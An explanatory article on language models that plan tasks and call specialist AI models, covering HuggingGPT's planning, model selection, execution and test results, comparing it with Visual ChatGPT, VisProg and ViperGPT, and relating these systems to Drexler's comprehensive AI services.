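# Language models that plan tasks and call specialist AI models

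## Expert models, model hubs and the idea of AI services

In this line of AI research, a controller is a language model that answers a request by breaking it into tasks, choosing another AI model for each one, and writing a reply from the results. Researchers built the first widely known controllers in 2023 by giving existing chat models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, written instructions and examples. HuggingGPT is the best known of these systems. By 2025 and 2026, other groups were training models specifically to be controllers, using reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earned high scores more likely.

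In 2019 Eric Drexler, then at Oxford, proposed that general intelligence could take the form of a large collection of task-focused AI services with no single agent in charge. A language model that calls specialist models also divides work among task-focused systems, but it departs from Drexler's proposal by having one model plan and assign the tasks.

### What a chat model could do in March 2023

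A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. A chat model is a language model trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A general model is a single model that handles many kinds of task. ChatGPT was one, since it could summarise, translate, write code and answer questions without separate training for each. Some general models handle text, images and sound together, but ChatGPT in early 2023 accepted and produced only text.

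OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 (Willison, 2023). The model could accept images as well as text, but OpenAI's *GPT-4* describes image input as a research preview. One partner company was helping to prepare it, and outside developers could send only text. So the products available that spring were limited to text even though the technology was not.

The other weakness was accuracy on narrow tasks. Developers usually got a good spam filter or sentiment classifier by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on labelled examples of that one task. Kocoń, Cichecki and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT*, compared ChatGPT with the best dedicated model they could find on each of 25 language tasks, and ChatGPT did worse on all of them. Its average score was 56.5 percent against 73.7 for the specialists, and on spam detection it scored 82.7 against 99.4. Without the eight tasks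 about emotion, the gap between the averages narrows to 69.7 against 80.0. GPT-4, which the same researchers could test on only five tasks, also did worse than the specialists on every one, though on two tests of inference between sentences it fell short by only 0.9 to 6.4 percent of the specialist's score.

In *Is ChatGPT a General-Purpose Natural Language Processing Task Solver?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found a wider gap in named entity recognition, the task of marking which words in a text are people, places, organisations and so on. On F1, a measure that runs to 100 and penalises both false finds and misses, ChatGPT scored 53.2 and the best fine-tuned model 94.6. But on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, ChatGPT reached 78.9 percent when it wrote out its reasoning, against 63.1 for the best earlier result in the comparison. That result came from Codex, another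 general language model, so ChatGPT had not beaten a specialist.

These comparisons favour the specialists somewhat. A fine-tuned model has trained on thousands of examples from the same dataset as the test, so it learns the annotators' conventions as well as the task. For example, Qin and colleagues report that ChatGPT marked the word "Bowling" as a miscellaneous entity and the annotators did not. ChatGPT scored 4.1 in that category and a specialist scored 83.0, and part of the difference is surely disagreement about what counts as miscellaneous. The wording of the prompt also affects the results. Kocoń and colleagues raised ChatGPT's score on a Polish sentiment task by as much as 14.8 points by rephrasing the prompt, though it remained well behind the specialist. Specialists still generally did better. *A Survey on the Real Power of ChatGPT* (2024) reports that ChatGPT trailed fine-tuned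 models across text classification, and that its accuracy dropped significantly as the number of possible labels grew. In one suicide-risk test its accuracy was 0.73, compared with 0.86 for a fine-tuned ALBERT, a far smaller model.

In *HuggingGPT*, Shen, Song and colleagues (2023) started from both weaknesses and added a third. Many real requests need several models run in a certain order, and a chat model alone had no way to schedule them.

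### Expert models

An expert model is a model that its developers have trained for one kind of task, such as object detection or speech recognition, and that a controller can call as a tool. ("Expert" has a second use in machine learning, for the sub-networks inside a "mixture-of-experts" model. Those are parts of a single network, and a controller cannot call them separately.)

DETR is an object detector that Nicolas Carion and colleagues released in 2020. They trained it on about 118,000 photographs in which people had marked and labelled the objects. For each new photograph, it makes 100 guesses, each with a label and a box, and labels many of them "no object". The program running it then discards every guess below a chosen confidence. Hugging Face's published description, *DETR (End-to-End Object Detection) model with ResNet-101 backbone*, includes a sample result for one photograph: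 two cats, two remote controls and a couch. The result gives the first cat a confidence of 0.998 and a box with its left, top, right and bottom edges at pixels 344, 25, 640 and 374, but it doesn't describe what the cats are doing.

Such high confidence on a sample photograph is a poor guide to the model's overall quality. DETR's average precision on the standard test set is 43.5 out of 100. Average precision is a strict measure, and missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes all lower it.

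An image captioner also takes an image as input, and it returns a sentence. The sample caption for Salesforce's *blip-image-captioning-base* is "a woman sitting on the beach with her dog". A user can also supply the opening words. Given "a photography of", the model adds "a woman and her dog". The caption describes the scene and the relation between the figures, but gives no positions or confidence score.

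The two outputs suit different uses. Another program can count the detector's labels or cut out the region inside a box. A person or a language model can use the sentence directly.

### Model hubs and model descriptions

A model hub is a public site where developers publish models with descriptions, and other people can download the models or run them remotely. The largest is Hugging Face, which now hosts over three million models by the count in its *Hub documentation*, far more than in 2023. Each model has a folder of files and may have a page called a model card. The card can include structured labels for the model's task, languages and test results, so that software can filter models by task without interpreting prose.

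A controller chooses a model by reading its description, the text explaining what the model does. The hub depends on people to write these descriptions, so their quality varies. The team that released DETR did not write a model card for it, so Hugging Face staff wrote one. The card carefully explains how the model works and how it was trained, but its "Intended uses & limitations" section names object detection as the use and lists no limitations. A controller that relied on descriptions alone would find no warning there about, say, crowded scenes or night photographs.

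The number of models is also a problem. GPT-4 at launch could take in 8,192 tokens (fragments of words) at a time, about a dozen pages by OpenAI's conversion, and a prompt that long cost roughly 25 cents. A dozen pages hold a few dozen short model descriptions at most, so something has to shorten the list before the language model chooses from it.

### Calling a tool

A tool, in this setting, is anything outside the language model that a program can run for it: a calculator, a search engine, another AI model. The language model itself runs nothing, since all it produces is text. A tool call is a piece of that text in an agreed format, and an ordinary program around the language model acts on it. With a captioner as the tool, the sequence goes like this:

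1. The developer puts into the prompt a list of the available tools, what each one does, and the format for calling it.
2. A user asks what is in a photograph. The language model writes a line such as `caption_image("beach.jpg")`.
3. The surrounding program recognises the line as a call, runs the captioner on that file and receives a sentence.
4. The program adds the sentence to the language model's input, and the language model carries on writing from there.

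Shen and colleagues credit Toolformer, a slightly earlier system, with pioneering this use of calls embedded in text. The method gets around the restriction to text, but it gives the language model little information about the picture. The model handles only a file name in step 2 and has only a one-line caption after step 4. The caption does not include the dog's colour, so if the user asks for it, the model can call a different tool, reply that it cannot tell, or guess.

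### Two models joined by hand

Engineers were combining models long before language models could do it for them. Suppose an engineer wants a program that describes photographs aloud for a blind user. One expert model turns the photograph into a sentence and a second turns the sentence into speech. Leaving out the lines that load the two models, the program is short:

```
result   = captioner("photo.jpg")
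sentence = result[0]["generated_text"]
audio    = speech_model(sentence)
play(audio)
```

The first line runs the captioner. Captioners on Hugging Face commonly return their text inside a small data structure, so the second line extracts the bare sentence for the speech model. The third line produces the sound and the fourth plays it.

In a fixed pipeline, an engineer chooses the models and their order before anyone uses the system. For example, one model captions an image and passes the text to a second model, which converts it to speech. Pokzy's *BLIP Fine-Tuned on Flickr8k (Image Captioning)* describes a small web application with a similar design, in which a captioning model generates an English sentence and a separate model translates it into Thai.

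A fixed program runs two models per photograph, so the amount of computation it needs is easy to predict. When the speech is wrong, the engineer can read the caption passed between them and see which model failed. But the program doesn't check whether the caption makes sense. A Hugging Face page titled *caption ai* shows a captioner returning "a woman in a hospital bed with a woman in a hospital bed", which the program above would read aloud. It would also respond to a request it wasn't built for, such as how many people are in the photograph, with another caption. To count people, the engineer would have to write a second program around a detector.

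A hand-written program is the baseline for judging a controller. When the job is known in advance, four lines of code do it without a language model, so there is no risk of a language model planning it badly. A controller is useful when requests vary too much for anyone to write a program for each. Twenty models allow 380 ordered pairs and 6,840 chains of three. Most of these would be nonsense, but the useful ones would still be too many to write by hand.

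### Comprehensive AI services

Drexler (2019) starts from components of this kind in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He objects to the habit of picturing advanced AI as one rational agent with its own goals, and instead proposes comprehensive AI services (CAIS), in which general intelligence is an extensible collection of task-focused services.

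For Drexler, a service is a task that a system performs for a client, such as a person who wants a translation or a program that needs an image labelled. In the example above, the captioner serves the program, and the program as a whole serves the listener. Broad services use narrower ones, and some exist to coordinate others.

In this model, the services are general as a collection, and no single service needs to be. The collection includes services that develop new services for tasks that the existing ones do not cover. Drexler holds that such a system "in itself constitutes general artificial intelligence", and rejects the assumption that general intelligence "necessarily entails unitary agency", meaning one agent that runs everything. CAIS still includes agents, as one class of product among others.

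A collection of services needs a way to match each task to the right service, and Drexler describes two. In static matching, engineers decide which service handles which task when they build the system, while in dynamic matching, the system chooses a service for each task as it runs. Drexler expected practical systems to combine the two.

The photograph reader uses only static matching. So does a program that sends photographs to a captioner and recordings to a transcriber, because the engineer fixed both pairings in advance. In dynamic matching, the program chooses a model at run time. This does not require a language model, since a program could score several captioners on each incoming photograph and pick the most promising. Drexler notes that algorithm selection, the study of such choices, had long been an active field. What was new in 2023 was a chat model that made the choice by reading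 plain-English descriptions and also drew up the list of tasks.

Systems in which a language model coordinates expert models are hard to classify. In Drexler's vocabulary, the controller could be one more service, which coordinates the narrower services provided by the expert models. But the controller also interprets the request, decides on the steps, judges the results and writes the answer. If most of the intelligence lies in those decisions, the system looks more like a single general agent that uses the expert models as tools. The same system diagram fits both descriptions.

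## How HuggingGPT turns one request into calls on several models

HuggingGPT consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it. Shen and colleagues, at Zhejiang University and Microsoft Research Asia, divided the process into four stages: task planning, model selection, task execution and response generation. The language model writes the plan, picks the expert models and writes the reply. The program runs the expert models and passes results from one to the next. The team used OpenAI's models as the language model, chiefly GPT-3.5, which then powered ChatGPT. It was a prompted controller, meaning that it had no further training for the job.

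Suppose a user uploads a photograph called e3.jpg and asks for a new picture of a girl reading a book, in the same pose as the person in the photograph. One kind of expert model can extract a pose from a photograph, and another can draw a picture that fits both a written description and a given pose. The request needs both models, and the pose has to be extracted before the new picture can be drawn.

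### Task planning

The controller receives the request inside a longer prompt, which also contains the rules for writing a plan, a list of permitted task types, several worked examples and the conversation so far. It has to answer in JSON, a text format of names and values that programs can read. Each task in the plan has four slots:

- `task` is the type of task, which must come from the list.
- `id` is a number that identifies the task within the plan.
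- `dep` holds the ids of any tasks whose results this task needs, or -1 if it needs none.
- `args` holds the inputs, which can be text or the location of an image, sound or video file.

For the picture of the girl, the plan has two tasks (JSON allows the slots in any order):

```
[{"id": 0, "task": "pose-detection", "dep": [-1],
  "args": {"image": "e3.jpg"}},
 {"id": 1, "task": "pose-text-to-image", "dep": [0],
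  "args": {"image": "<resource>-0",
           "text": "a girl reading a book"}}]
```

Task 0 finds the pose in e3.jpg and depends on no other task. Task 1 draws the picture, and the 0 in its `dep` slot makes it wait for task 0. Task 1's image input is a placeholder, `<resource>-0`, because the pose image doesn't exist yet when the controller writes the plan.

This plan is one of the worked examples that Shen and colleagues put in the prompt, and it contains a mistake. In the accompanying request, the user asks for a "HED image", a drawing of the edges in a photograph, but the plan is to detect a pose. In a longer demonstration in the same paper, the user does ask for the pose, and the controller's plan begins with the same two steps.

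The prompt's other examples need no placeholders. A question about how many objects are in a photograph becomes a single object-detection task. A question about which animal is in a photograph and what it is doing becomes four tasks on the same file: captioning, classification, object detection and visual question answering. From examples like this, the controller can learn to call several models on one picture.

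The list of task types restricts the controller much more than the examples do. The paper's list has 24 types, including translation, image segmentation and text-to-video. The controller can combine them freely but cannot add new ones. It cannot handle a request for a piano tune, even if the hub holds a model that composes music, because no task type covers it. People wrote the list in advance, and the language model chooses task types from it, puts the tasks in order and fills in their inputs.

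A program can't run a plan that breaks the format, so Shen and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which makes a language model take the most likely next token every time instead of sampling. They also raised the odds of tokens that the format requires, such as an opening brace. The code in *awesome chat*, a Hugging Face copy of the project's main program, discards the controller's `dep` values and recomputes them from the placeholders. If the plan isn't valid JSON, the code passes the conversation to the language model as ordinary chat, and the user gets an answer without help from any expert model.

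The controller writes the whole plan before any expert model runs, whereas some other 2023 systems chose each step after seeing the result of the previous one.

### Model selection

The plan names types of task and leaves open which models will do them. Choosing a model for a task takes four steps:

1. The program keeps only the models on the hub whose task type matches.
2. It ranks them by number of downloads.
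3. It puts the top few into a prompt, with their model descriptions. The paper calls this number K.
4. The controller replies with the id of one model and a reason for the choice.

The first three steps exist because prompt length is limited, and they make most of the selection before the language model reads anything. The public demo set K to five and cut each description to its first 100 characters, or about one sentence. The opening sentence of a model description is often uninformative. One captioner's begins "This is an image captioning model trained by @ydshieh in flax", which gives the task, the trainer and the software but no information about how good the captions are. The description of FLAN-T5, a text model from Google, begins "If you already know T5, FLAN-T5 is just better at everything". When the controller has only such sentences to read, it has to choose between models based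 on how their own developers promote them.

In a footnote, Shen and colleagues defend ranking models by downloads, suggesting that downloads reflect a model's popularity and quality "to some extent". This is a reasonable rough filter, since a model that thousands of people use probably works. But it favours older models, and an excellent detector published last week would have too few downloads to reach the shortlist. Popularity can also count twice, first in the shortlist and then in the final choice. In one of the paper's sample replies, one reason given for choosing the object detector DETR is that it has the most downloads.

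The published program's code, in *awesome chat*, fixes the model for the picture of the girl in advance, so the controller doesn't choose it. The code assigns a fixed ControlNet model to every task that steers an image generator with a pose, an outline or a depth map. ControlNet is a family of add-on networks built for this purpose. The code also records a ready-made reason for the choice, "ControlNet is the best model for this task." In Drexler's terms this is static matching, although HuggingGPT is known for dynamic matching.

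The same code sends five types of text task, including translation and summarisation, straight to ChatGPT, which saves time and money. Translation requests therefore never reach the specialist translators on the hub, although one of the stated reasons for building HuggingGPT was that specialists beat chat models at some tasks. For the other task types, such as object detection, image classification and speech recognition, the controller chooses a model if more than one candidate is running when the request arrives.

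Shen and colleagues say that using descriptions keeps the system open. A developer can add a model by supplying its description, without retraining the controller or rewriting the prompt. This is an advantage over a system whose controller must be trained on each tool. In the published program, though, the candidates come from a saved file, so a new model becomes available only after someone adds it to the file.

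### Task execution

The program now runs the pose detector on e3.jpg. The detector returns an image of the body's position, something like a stick figure, and the program saves it under a new file name. Before it starts task 1, it looks up the result of task 0 and puts that file name where the placeholder was:

```
before:  "image": "<resource>-0"
after:   "image": "images/pose.png"
```

The image generator then receives the words "a girl reading a book" and the stick figure, and draws the picture. The language model is not involved in this stage. To make the replacement, the program fetches the result of the task identified by the number after the hyphen.

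The lookup has a fallback for missing results that can hide a failure. If the pose detector crashes, the code in *awesome chat* records the error and still starts the image generator. With no pose image to pass on, the code passes the failed task's input, the original photograph. The generator then processes the photograph as if it were a stick figure, and the user may receive a finished picture that has little to do with the pose.

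The two tasks in this plan have to run one after the other. A slightly larger request allows some overlap. *JARVIS* (2023), the code repository for HuggingGPT, gives the example of a user who wants a new image based on the pose in one photograph and the content of another. The plan has three tasks:

| Task | Input | Waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Pose detection | first photograph | nothing |
| Captioning | second photograph | nothing |
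| Image generation | the pose and the caption | pose detection and captioning |

Pose detection and captioning don't use each other's output, so the program can run them at the same time. If pose detection takes three seconds and captioning takes two, the image generator can start after three seconds instead of five. The program uses only the `dep` slots to decide which tasks can run together. It goes through the list of waiting tasks and starts every task whose required results are ready. If there are none to start, it checks again half a second later. After about 80 seconds of such waiting, it stops launching tasks and moves on to the reply.

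In the paper's longer demonstration, the user asks for an image of the girl in the boy's pose and then for a spoken description of the new image. Shen and colleagues count three tasks in that request, but the controller planned six. After the pose detector and the image generator, it scheduled a classifier, an object detector and a captioner, which can all work on the new image in parallel. A speech model then reads the caption aloud. Arrows drawn from each task to every task that needs its result would branch but never form a loop. Computer scientists call this structure a directed acyclic graph, and one of the paper's tests uses plans of this kind.

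HuggingGPT runs an expert model on the user's own machine if a copy is available there, because that is faster. Otherwise it uses Hugging Face's hosted service, which covers more models. The recommended local installation in *JARVIS* required a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory and 284 gigabytes of disk space, of which ControlNet took 126. A lighter version needed no downloads but could use only the models that were running reliably on the hosted service. The program leaves out any model that isn't loaded in either place, so a user could reach far fewer models than the hub contained.

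### Response generation

The last prompt contains the user's request, the plan, the chosen models and their results. It also contains instructions for the controller to answer the request directly, then describe how the system arrived at the answer, give the full path of any file, and report failure if the results are empty.

The controller receives most results as structured text. If the user asks how many objects are in a photograph, the controller counts the entries in the detector's list. If the user asks what an animal is doing, the controller receives several candidate answers with a score for each and can turn the best one into a sentence.

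The controller receives only a file path for the picture of the girl, so it can tell the user where the picture is but cannot check that it shows a girl, a book or the right pose. The prompt in the public demo includes a warning that some results may be wrong and an instruction to consider them carefully, but the controller cannot judge an image from its file name. In the longer demonstration, a captioning model described the new image as "a girl sitting on a bed reading a book", which gave the controller some evidence that the generator had followed the description. The caption doesn't mention the pose.

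### Tests of the plans

Shen and colleagues treated planning as the most important stage because every later stage depends on it. To test planning, they collected 3,497 requests from annotators. Writing correct plans by hand would have been a lot of work, so they had GPT-4 write them and used those plans as the right answers. GPT-4 labeled 1,450 requests as needing a single task, 1,917 as needing a sequence of tasks and 130 as needing a branching graph of tasks.

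The scoring covered only the types of task in a plan, not their inputs, so a plan that sent the wrong photograph to the right kind of model would count as correct. For single tasks, the researchers measured how often the controller named the same type as the label. For sequences, they used F1. F1 suits graphs less well because several different graphs can satisfy the same request, so they also asked GPT-4 to judge whether each plan was acceptable. They compared GPT-3.5 with Alpaca and Vicuna, two small open models built on Meta's LLaMA.

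| Controller | Single tasks named correctly | F1 on sequences | Graph plans that GPT-4 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7b | 6.5% | 22.8 | 13.1% |
| Vicuna-7b | 23.9% | 22.9 | 19.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.6% | 51.9 | 50.5% |

For single tasks, GPT-3.5 was right more than twice as often as Vicuna. It still failed on nearly half of these requests, which required choosing one item from a list of 24.

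Some of those failures were probably harmless. In one of the paper's sample runs, a user asks how many objects are in a photograph, and the controller plans both captioning and object detection. The worked example in the prompt uses only object detection for almost the same question. A test that requires an exact match with the shorter plan would mark the longer one wrong, even though both give the user a count. The paper doesn't separate unnecessary tasks like this one from real misunderstandings.

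The labels are a bigger worry, because scores based on them measure agreement with GPT-4, which can be wrong. Shen and colleagues partly checked this by having expert annotators write plans for 46 complex requests, 24 sequences and 22 graphs. GPT-4 reached only 41.4 percent on these sequences and 58.3 percent on the graphs. The requests were harder than average, and a person's plan isn't the only good one, so GPT-4's labels on the large set were presumably better than those figures suggest. But a fair number of the "correct" sequences and graphs must have been questionable. The human-labelled set is also too small for precise conclusions, since a single request can move a score by over four points and the usual margin of error is about plus or minus 20 points.

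The researchers also varied the worked examples in the prompt. Examples that covered more types of task improved the plans moderately. Adding more examples helped slightly, with little further gain beyond four. It seems that a few examples were enough to convey the format, and that the remaining mistakes came from the language model misinterpreting the request.

### Tests of whole requests

To test whether users got what they asked for, Shen and colleagues wrote 130 further requests and had three human experts judge the system at each stage. The experts measured the passing rate (the share of plans or model selections that the program could execute), the rationality rate (the share that made sense for the request) and the success rate (the share of requests that the final result satisfied).

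| Controller | Plans that passed | Plans that made sense | Selections that passed | Selections that made sense | Requests resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-13b | 51.0% | 32.2% | not reported | not reported | 6.9% |
| Vicuna-13b | 79.4% | 58.4% | not reported | not reported | 15.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.2% | 78.5% | 93.9% | 84.3% | 63.1% |

With GPT-3.5, more than nine in ten plans and more than nine in ten selections passed, yet the system resolved only about 82 of the 130 requests. This is partly because a plan can pass without doing what the user asked. For example, a plan that captions a photograph will run even if the user wanted the objects counted.

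A request succeeds only if every stage does, so multiplying the stages' success rates gives a rough estimate of how many requests succeed. If 91.2 percent of plans and 93.9 percent of selections pass, about 86 percent of requests get through both stages. With the stricter rates, which count only plans and selections that made sense, the figure falls to about 66 percent (78.5 percent of 84.3 percent), close to the 63.1 percent of requests that the system resolved. Taken at face value, that leaves only a few points for mistakes by the expert models and in the final reply. The match may be partly luck, though, because the calculation assumes that bad plans and bad selections occur independently, and it is unclear from the paper whether the human experts judged selections only where the plan was sound.

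The same arithmetic applies to the tasks within a plan. If each task succeeds 90 percent of the time and the request needs all of them, a four-task plan succeeds 66 percent of the time and a five-task plan 59 percent. Vicuna-13b's success rate fell far more between planning and the final reply. More than half of its plans made sense, but fewer than one in six requests ended successfully. Without selection rates for Vicuna, it's hard to tell whether the drop came from poor model choices or bad replies.

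The way the researchers wrote the 130 requests raises the success rate in one respect and lowers it in another. They drew three to five task types at random from Hugging Face's list and made up a request to fit them, discarding any combination that didn't suggest one. Existing types of model could therefore, in principle, handle every request, which may not be true of requests from real users. But three to five tasks is more than the average of 1.8 in the large planning set, and longer plans have more places to fail.

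No test compared HuggingGPT with a fixed pipeline written by an engineer. For the picture of the girl, the pipeline would be two lines of code, one that calls the pose detector and one that passes its output to the image generator. That program would handle only one kind of request, so a fair test would have to use a mixture of requests and count the engineer's time. Without such a test, the 63.1 percent shows that the method often worked in 2023, but not how much less reliable it was than a program written by hand.

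The tests also do not show whether reading the model descriptions helped. The simplest alternative, always choosing the most downloaded model of the right type, would need no language model. It would also never select a model of the wrong type, so it might have scored about as well as the controller, which scored 93.9 percent.

All of these scores are historical. Vicuna and Alpaca were early attempts to turn a small open model into a chat model, and OpenAI has replaced GPT-3.5 several times. Shen and colleagues updated their public demo for GPT-4 in October 2023. TaskBench, a later benchmark from the same group, tests planning on a larger scale.

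### Four limits

Shen and colleagues named four weaknesses of the system: prompt length, instability, plan quality and delay. Later language models have eased some of these much more than others.

The limit on prompt length has improved the most. When a conversation grew too long, the published program deleted the oldest exchanges until at least 800 tokens were free. A larger version of GPT-4 accepted 32,000 tokens, but the researchers considered even that too little for connecting large numbers of models. Leading models now accept around a million tokens, which is enough for thousands of full model descriptions. But a program still has to shortlist models, because descriptions of the three million now on Hugging Face would take up about 75 million tokens at 100 characters (roughly 25 tokens) each.

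The researchers used "instability" to mean that a language model sometimes ignores its instructions or gives a wrong answer, which then causes an error in the program. The published code has many safeguards against this. For example, if the controller's choice of model isn't valid JSON, the code searches the text for anything that looks like a model id. Developers can now force a language model's output to follow a given format exactly, which prevents formatting errors, but the plan itself can still be wrong.

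Shen and colleagues wrote that they could not ensure a plan would always be feasible or the best available. They also expected planning to become harder as the list of task types grows, because the controller has more ways to go wrong. Newer models plan much better than GPT-3.5 did, and some research groups have trained models specifically as controllers. Both changes make bad plans less common, but they can still occur.

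Delay has been harder to reduce. In the paper's description, the controller makes one call to plan, one per task to choose a model, and one to write the reply. That comes to eight calls for the six-task demonstration, and the expert models need time to run as well. Language models have become faster, but many of them now write out long reasoning before they answer, which offsets some of the gain. A developer can save calls by choosing the models for all the tasks at once, or by fixing some choices in code as the published program does. Some waiting would remain, because the controller can't choose models before it has a plan or write the reply until the last expert model has finished.

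## Other designs of 2023, from step-by-step calls to written programs

HuggingGPT's controller writes a complete list of tasks before any expert model runs. Other researchers working at about the same time had the language model issue one call at a time, write a short program, or list only the tool names. The form of these instructions determines whether the controller can respond to a bad result and affects how easily a person can find out what went wrong.

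### One call at a time

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Visual ChatGPT*, connected ChatGPT to 22 vision models. In their opening example, a user uploads a photograph of a yellow flower and asks for a red flower based on the photograph's depth, and then for a cartoon version. (Depth here means a map of how far each part of the scene is from the camera.) The request takes four steps:

1. The controller calls a depth estimator on the photograph and gets back the file name of the depth map.
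2. The controller calls a model that draws pictures from a depth map and a description, and gives it that file name and a description of a red flower.
3. The program returns a second file name, and the controller calls another model to turn the picture into a cartoon.
4. The controller decides that it needs no more tools and sends the user the result.

At each step, the program ends the prompt with a cue for the controller to decide whether it needs another tool. The controller makes no plan beforehand, although in this example the user more or less supplies one by wording the request "step by step".

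The controller handles only text, so Wu and colleagues put each image's history into its file name. For example, `ui3c_edge-of_o0ec_nji9dcgf.png` is an edge drawing, ui3c, made from image o0ec, which goes back to the original image nji9dcgf. The controller can use this name to work out what kind of image it has and where it came from but, as with HuggingGPT, not whether the picture is right.

The controller could check whether the flower came out red by calling a model that answers questions about images, one of the 22 available, but the design doesn't require it to. Wu and colleagues concluded that the system still needed a self-correction module to compare results with what the user wanted, and they expected this module to make the system much slower. Calling models one at a time therefore allowed the controller to correct mistakes, but it often lacked the information needed to detect them.

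The controller could respond to problems that showed up as text. When the researchers removed a tool's name from the prompt, the controller tried names until one matched an existing tool or an error occurred. When a request was ambiguous about which image to use, it prompted the user to clarify. These are single demonstrations, and Wu and colleagues did not measure how often the system satisfied a request.

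Visual ChatGPT also has no model selection stage like HuggingGPT's. The controller picks a tool, and engineers have already decided which model each tool runs. For instance, a question about an image always goes to the same BLIP model from Salesforce.

### Planning in advance or step by step

Shen and colleagues compared HuggingGPT's planning with that of AutoGPT, AgentGPT and BabyAGI, three experimental programs from early 2023 that used a language model to work through everyday requests. All three planned one task at a time. AutoGPT also checked whether each task was appropriate before doing it.

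Shen and colleagues thought that planning step by step takes many calls to the language model, and that one wrong step can cause an endless loop. Planning in advance takes a single call and always produces a plan, though it may be a bad one. They didn't test the two approaches against each other, but found it hard to say which was better and suggested that each could borrow from the other.

Planning in advance doesn't always reduce the number of calls to the language model. In the flower example, a step-by-step controller needs four calls, one for each of the three tools and one for the reply. HuggingGPT would need five, since it plans and chooses models in separate calls. But with a plan, the number of calls is known before any task runs, and tasks that don't depend on each other can run at the same time. A step-by-step controller that makes one call at a time has to wait for each result.

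The advantage of step-by-step calls is clearest when a model crashes. When HuggingGPT's pose detector fails, the published code starts the image generator anyway. A step-by-step controller would receive the error message before choosing its next call, so it could try another tool or tell the user. It could also keep calling the same broken tool forever. A limit on the number of steps would prevent that, but it would also cut off some long requests that were going well.

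### Writing a program

A language model can also write its plan as a computer program in which some of the functions are vision models. *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) introduced one such system, VisProg, built at the Allen Institute for AI. Its 20 modules include object detectors, an image generator and ordinary functions for jobs such as cropping and counting. GPT-3 received example instructions paired with hand-written programs, then a new instruction, and wrote a program for it without access to the image.

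VisProg has its own small programming language, in which each line calls one module and stores the result. Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023), in *ViperGPT*, had OpenAI's Codex write ordinary Python instead. One of their examples is a photograph of two children and a plate of muffins, with the question of how many muffins each child can have for it to be fair. Codex wrote this program (with variable names shortened here):

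```
def execute_command(image):
    photo   = ImagePatch(image)
    muffins = photo.find("muffin")
    kids    = photo.find("kid")
    return str(len(muffins) // len(kids))
```

The `find` function runs GLIP, an object detector that accepts any short noun phrase. It finds eight muffins and two children, and Python divides 8 by 2 to get the answer, 4. Codex interpreted "fair" as an equal split. Codex received a description of each function, with its inputs, outputs and some examples of use, but not the code behind it. An engineer can therefore replace GLIP with a better detector without changing the descriptions.

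If the detector missed a muffin, the program would divide seven by two, round down and return 3. The program would not flag the error, but a person who looked at the stored values would see a count of seven and know the error came from the detector.

Programs can also contain loops and conditions. Given a photograph of several drinks and told to find the one without alcohol, Codex wrote a loop that takes each drink in turn, uses the vision model BLIP-2 to identify it, uses GPT-3 to check whether it contains alcohol, and stops at the first drink that does not. The steps that run depend on what the models return, even though Codex wrote the whole program in advance. This falls between HuggingGPT's fixed list and Visual ChatGPT's step-by-step calls, because the program can react to a result only if Codex wrote code to handle it.

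### Programs against single models

Both groups compared their programs with end-to-end models, meaning single neural networks that go straight from an image and a question to an answer. The tests differ in what they ask for:

- GQA has questions about photographs that take several steps to answer.
- RefCOCO asks for a box around the object that a phrase describes.
- OK-VQA has questions that need outside knowledge.
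- NExT-QA has multiple-choice questions about videos.
- NLVRv2 asks whether a statement about a pair of images is true.

| Test | Written program | Best other model not trained for the test | Best model trained for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA, a sample | VisProg, 50.5% | 47.8% | not reported |
| GQA | ViperGPT, 48.1% | 44.7% | 72.1% |
| RefCOCO | ViperGPT, 72.0% | 58.6% | 94.0% |
| OK-VQA | ViperGPT, 51.9% | 50.6% | 58.8% |
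| NExT-QA | ViperGPT, 60.0% | not reported | 63.1% |
| NLVRv2 | VisProg, 62.4% | not reported | 76.3% |

The most informative comparisons are between a program and one of the models it calls. VisProg scored 2.7 points higher on the GQA sample than its question-answering model, ViLT, which scored 47.8 percent alone. ViperGPT scored 3.4 points higher than BLIP-2 alone on GQA, and 17 points higher than GLIP's 55.0 on RefCOCO. The gain was largest on RefCOCO, probably because a phrase such as "the cup left of the plate" is easy to split into finding two things and comparing their positions.

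VisProg's gain also took extra work. Gupta and Kembhavi reached 50.5 percent by running the system five times on each question, with different examples in the prompt, and taking a majority vote. A single run with randomly chosen examples scored 48.2, hardly better than ViLT alone. A single run with hand-picked examples, some chosen to cover earlier failures, scored 50.0.

Where a model trained for the test was available for comparison, it did better by 3 to 24 points, with one exception. On a harder subset of NExT-QA, ViperGPT scored 56.4 percent on questions about causes and the best trained model scored 47.8, even though ViperGPT had no video model and treated each video as a series of still images. On these results, writing a program was a good option in 2023 for a task without training data, but when thousands of labelled examples already existed, training a single model on them usually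 gave better answers.

Gupta and Kembhavi also looked into why the programs failed. VisProg produces a web page that shows the input and output of every line of a program, including the images, and they read about 100 of these pages for each kind of task. On GQA the most common cause was that the language model wrote a wrong program, which affected 16 percent of the sample. On NLVRv2 the larger problem was the question-answering model, and they estimated that a better one could improve results by up to 24 percent.

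They then used the pages to reword instructions that had failed, for example by asking for a "kitchen appliance" instead of an "item". On a task of naming people and objects in pictures, this raised the F1 score from 63.7 to 75.7. They had already seen the errors on those same pictures, so the increase shows that the record of each step helped with repairs, but it doesn't measure how well a new user would do on the first attempt.

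### From neural module networks to 2025

The idea of assembling a program for each question is older than chat models. In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (2015), Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues broke each question into its grammatical parts and used them to connect small neural networks, called modules, such as one for recognising dogs and one for classifying colours. The questions "where is the dog?" and "what color is the dog?" can both use the dog module. The researchers trained all the modules together.

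Their weak point was parsing the question, which *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a survey of the field, describes as a bottleneck. The survey reports that Andreas and colleagues worked around it by averaging their system's answer with that of a conventional network. Later researchers trained a network to choose the layout, but according to Surís and colleagues, training the layout and the modules together was difficult, and the modules often failed to learn their intended separate jobs. VisProg and ViperGPT avoid both problems by replacing the parser with a language model and using modules that others have already trained for known jobs.

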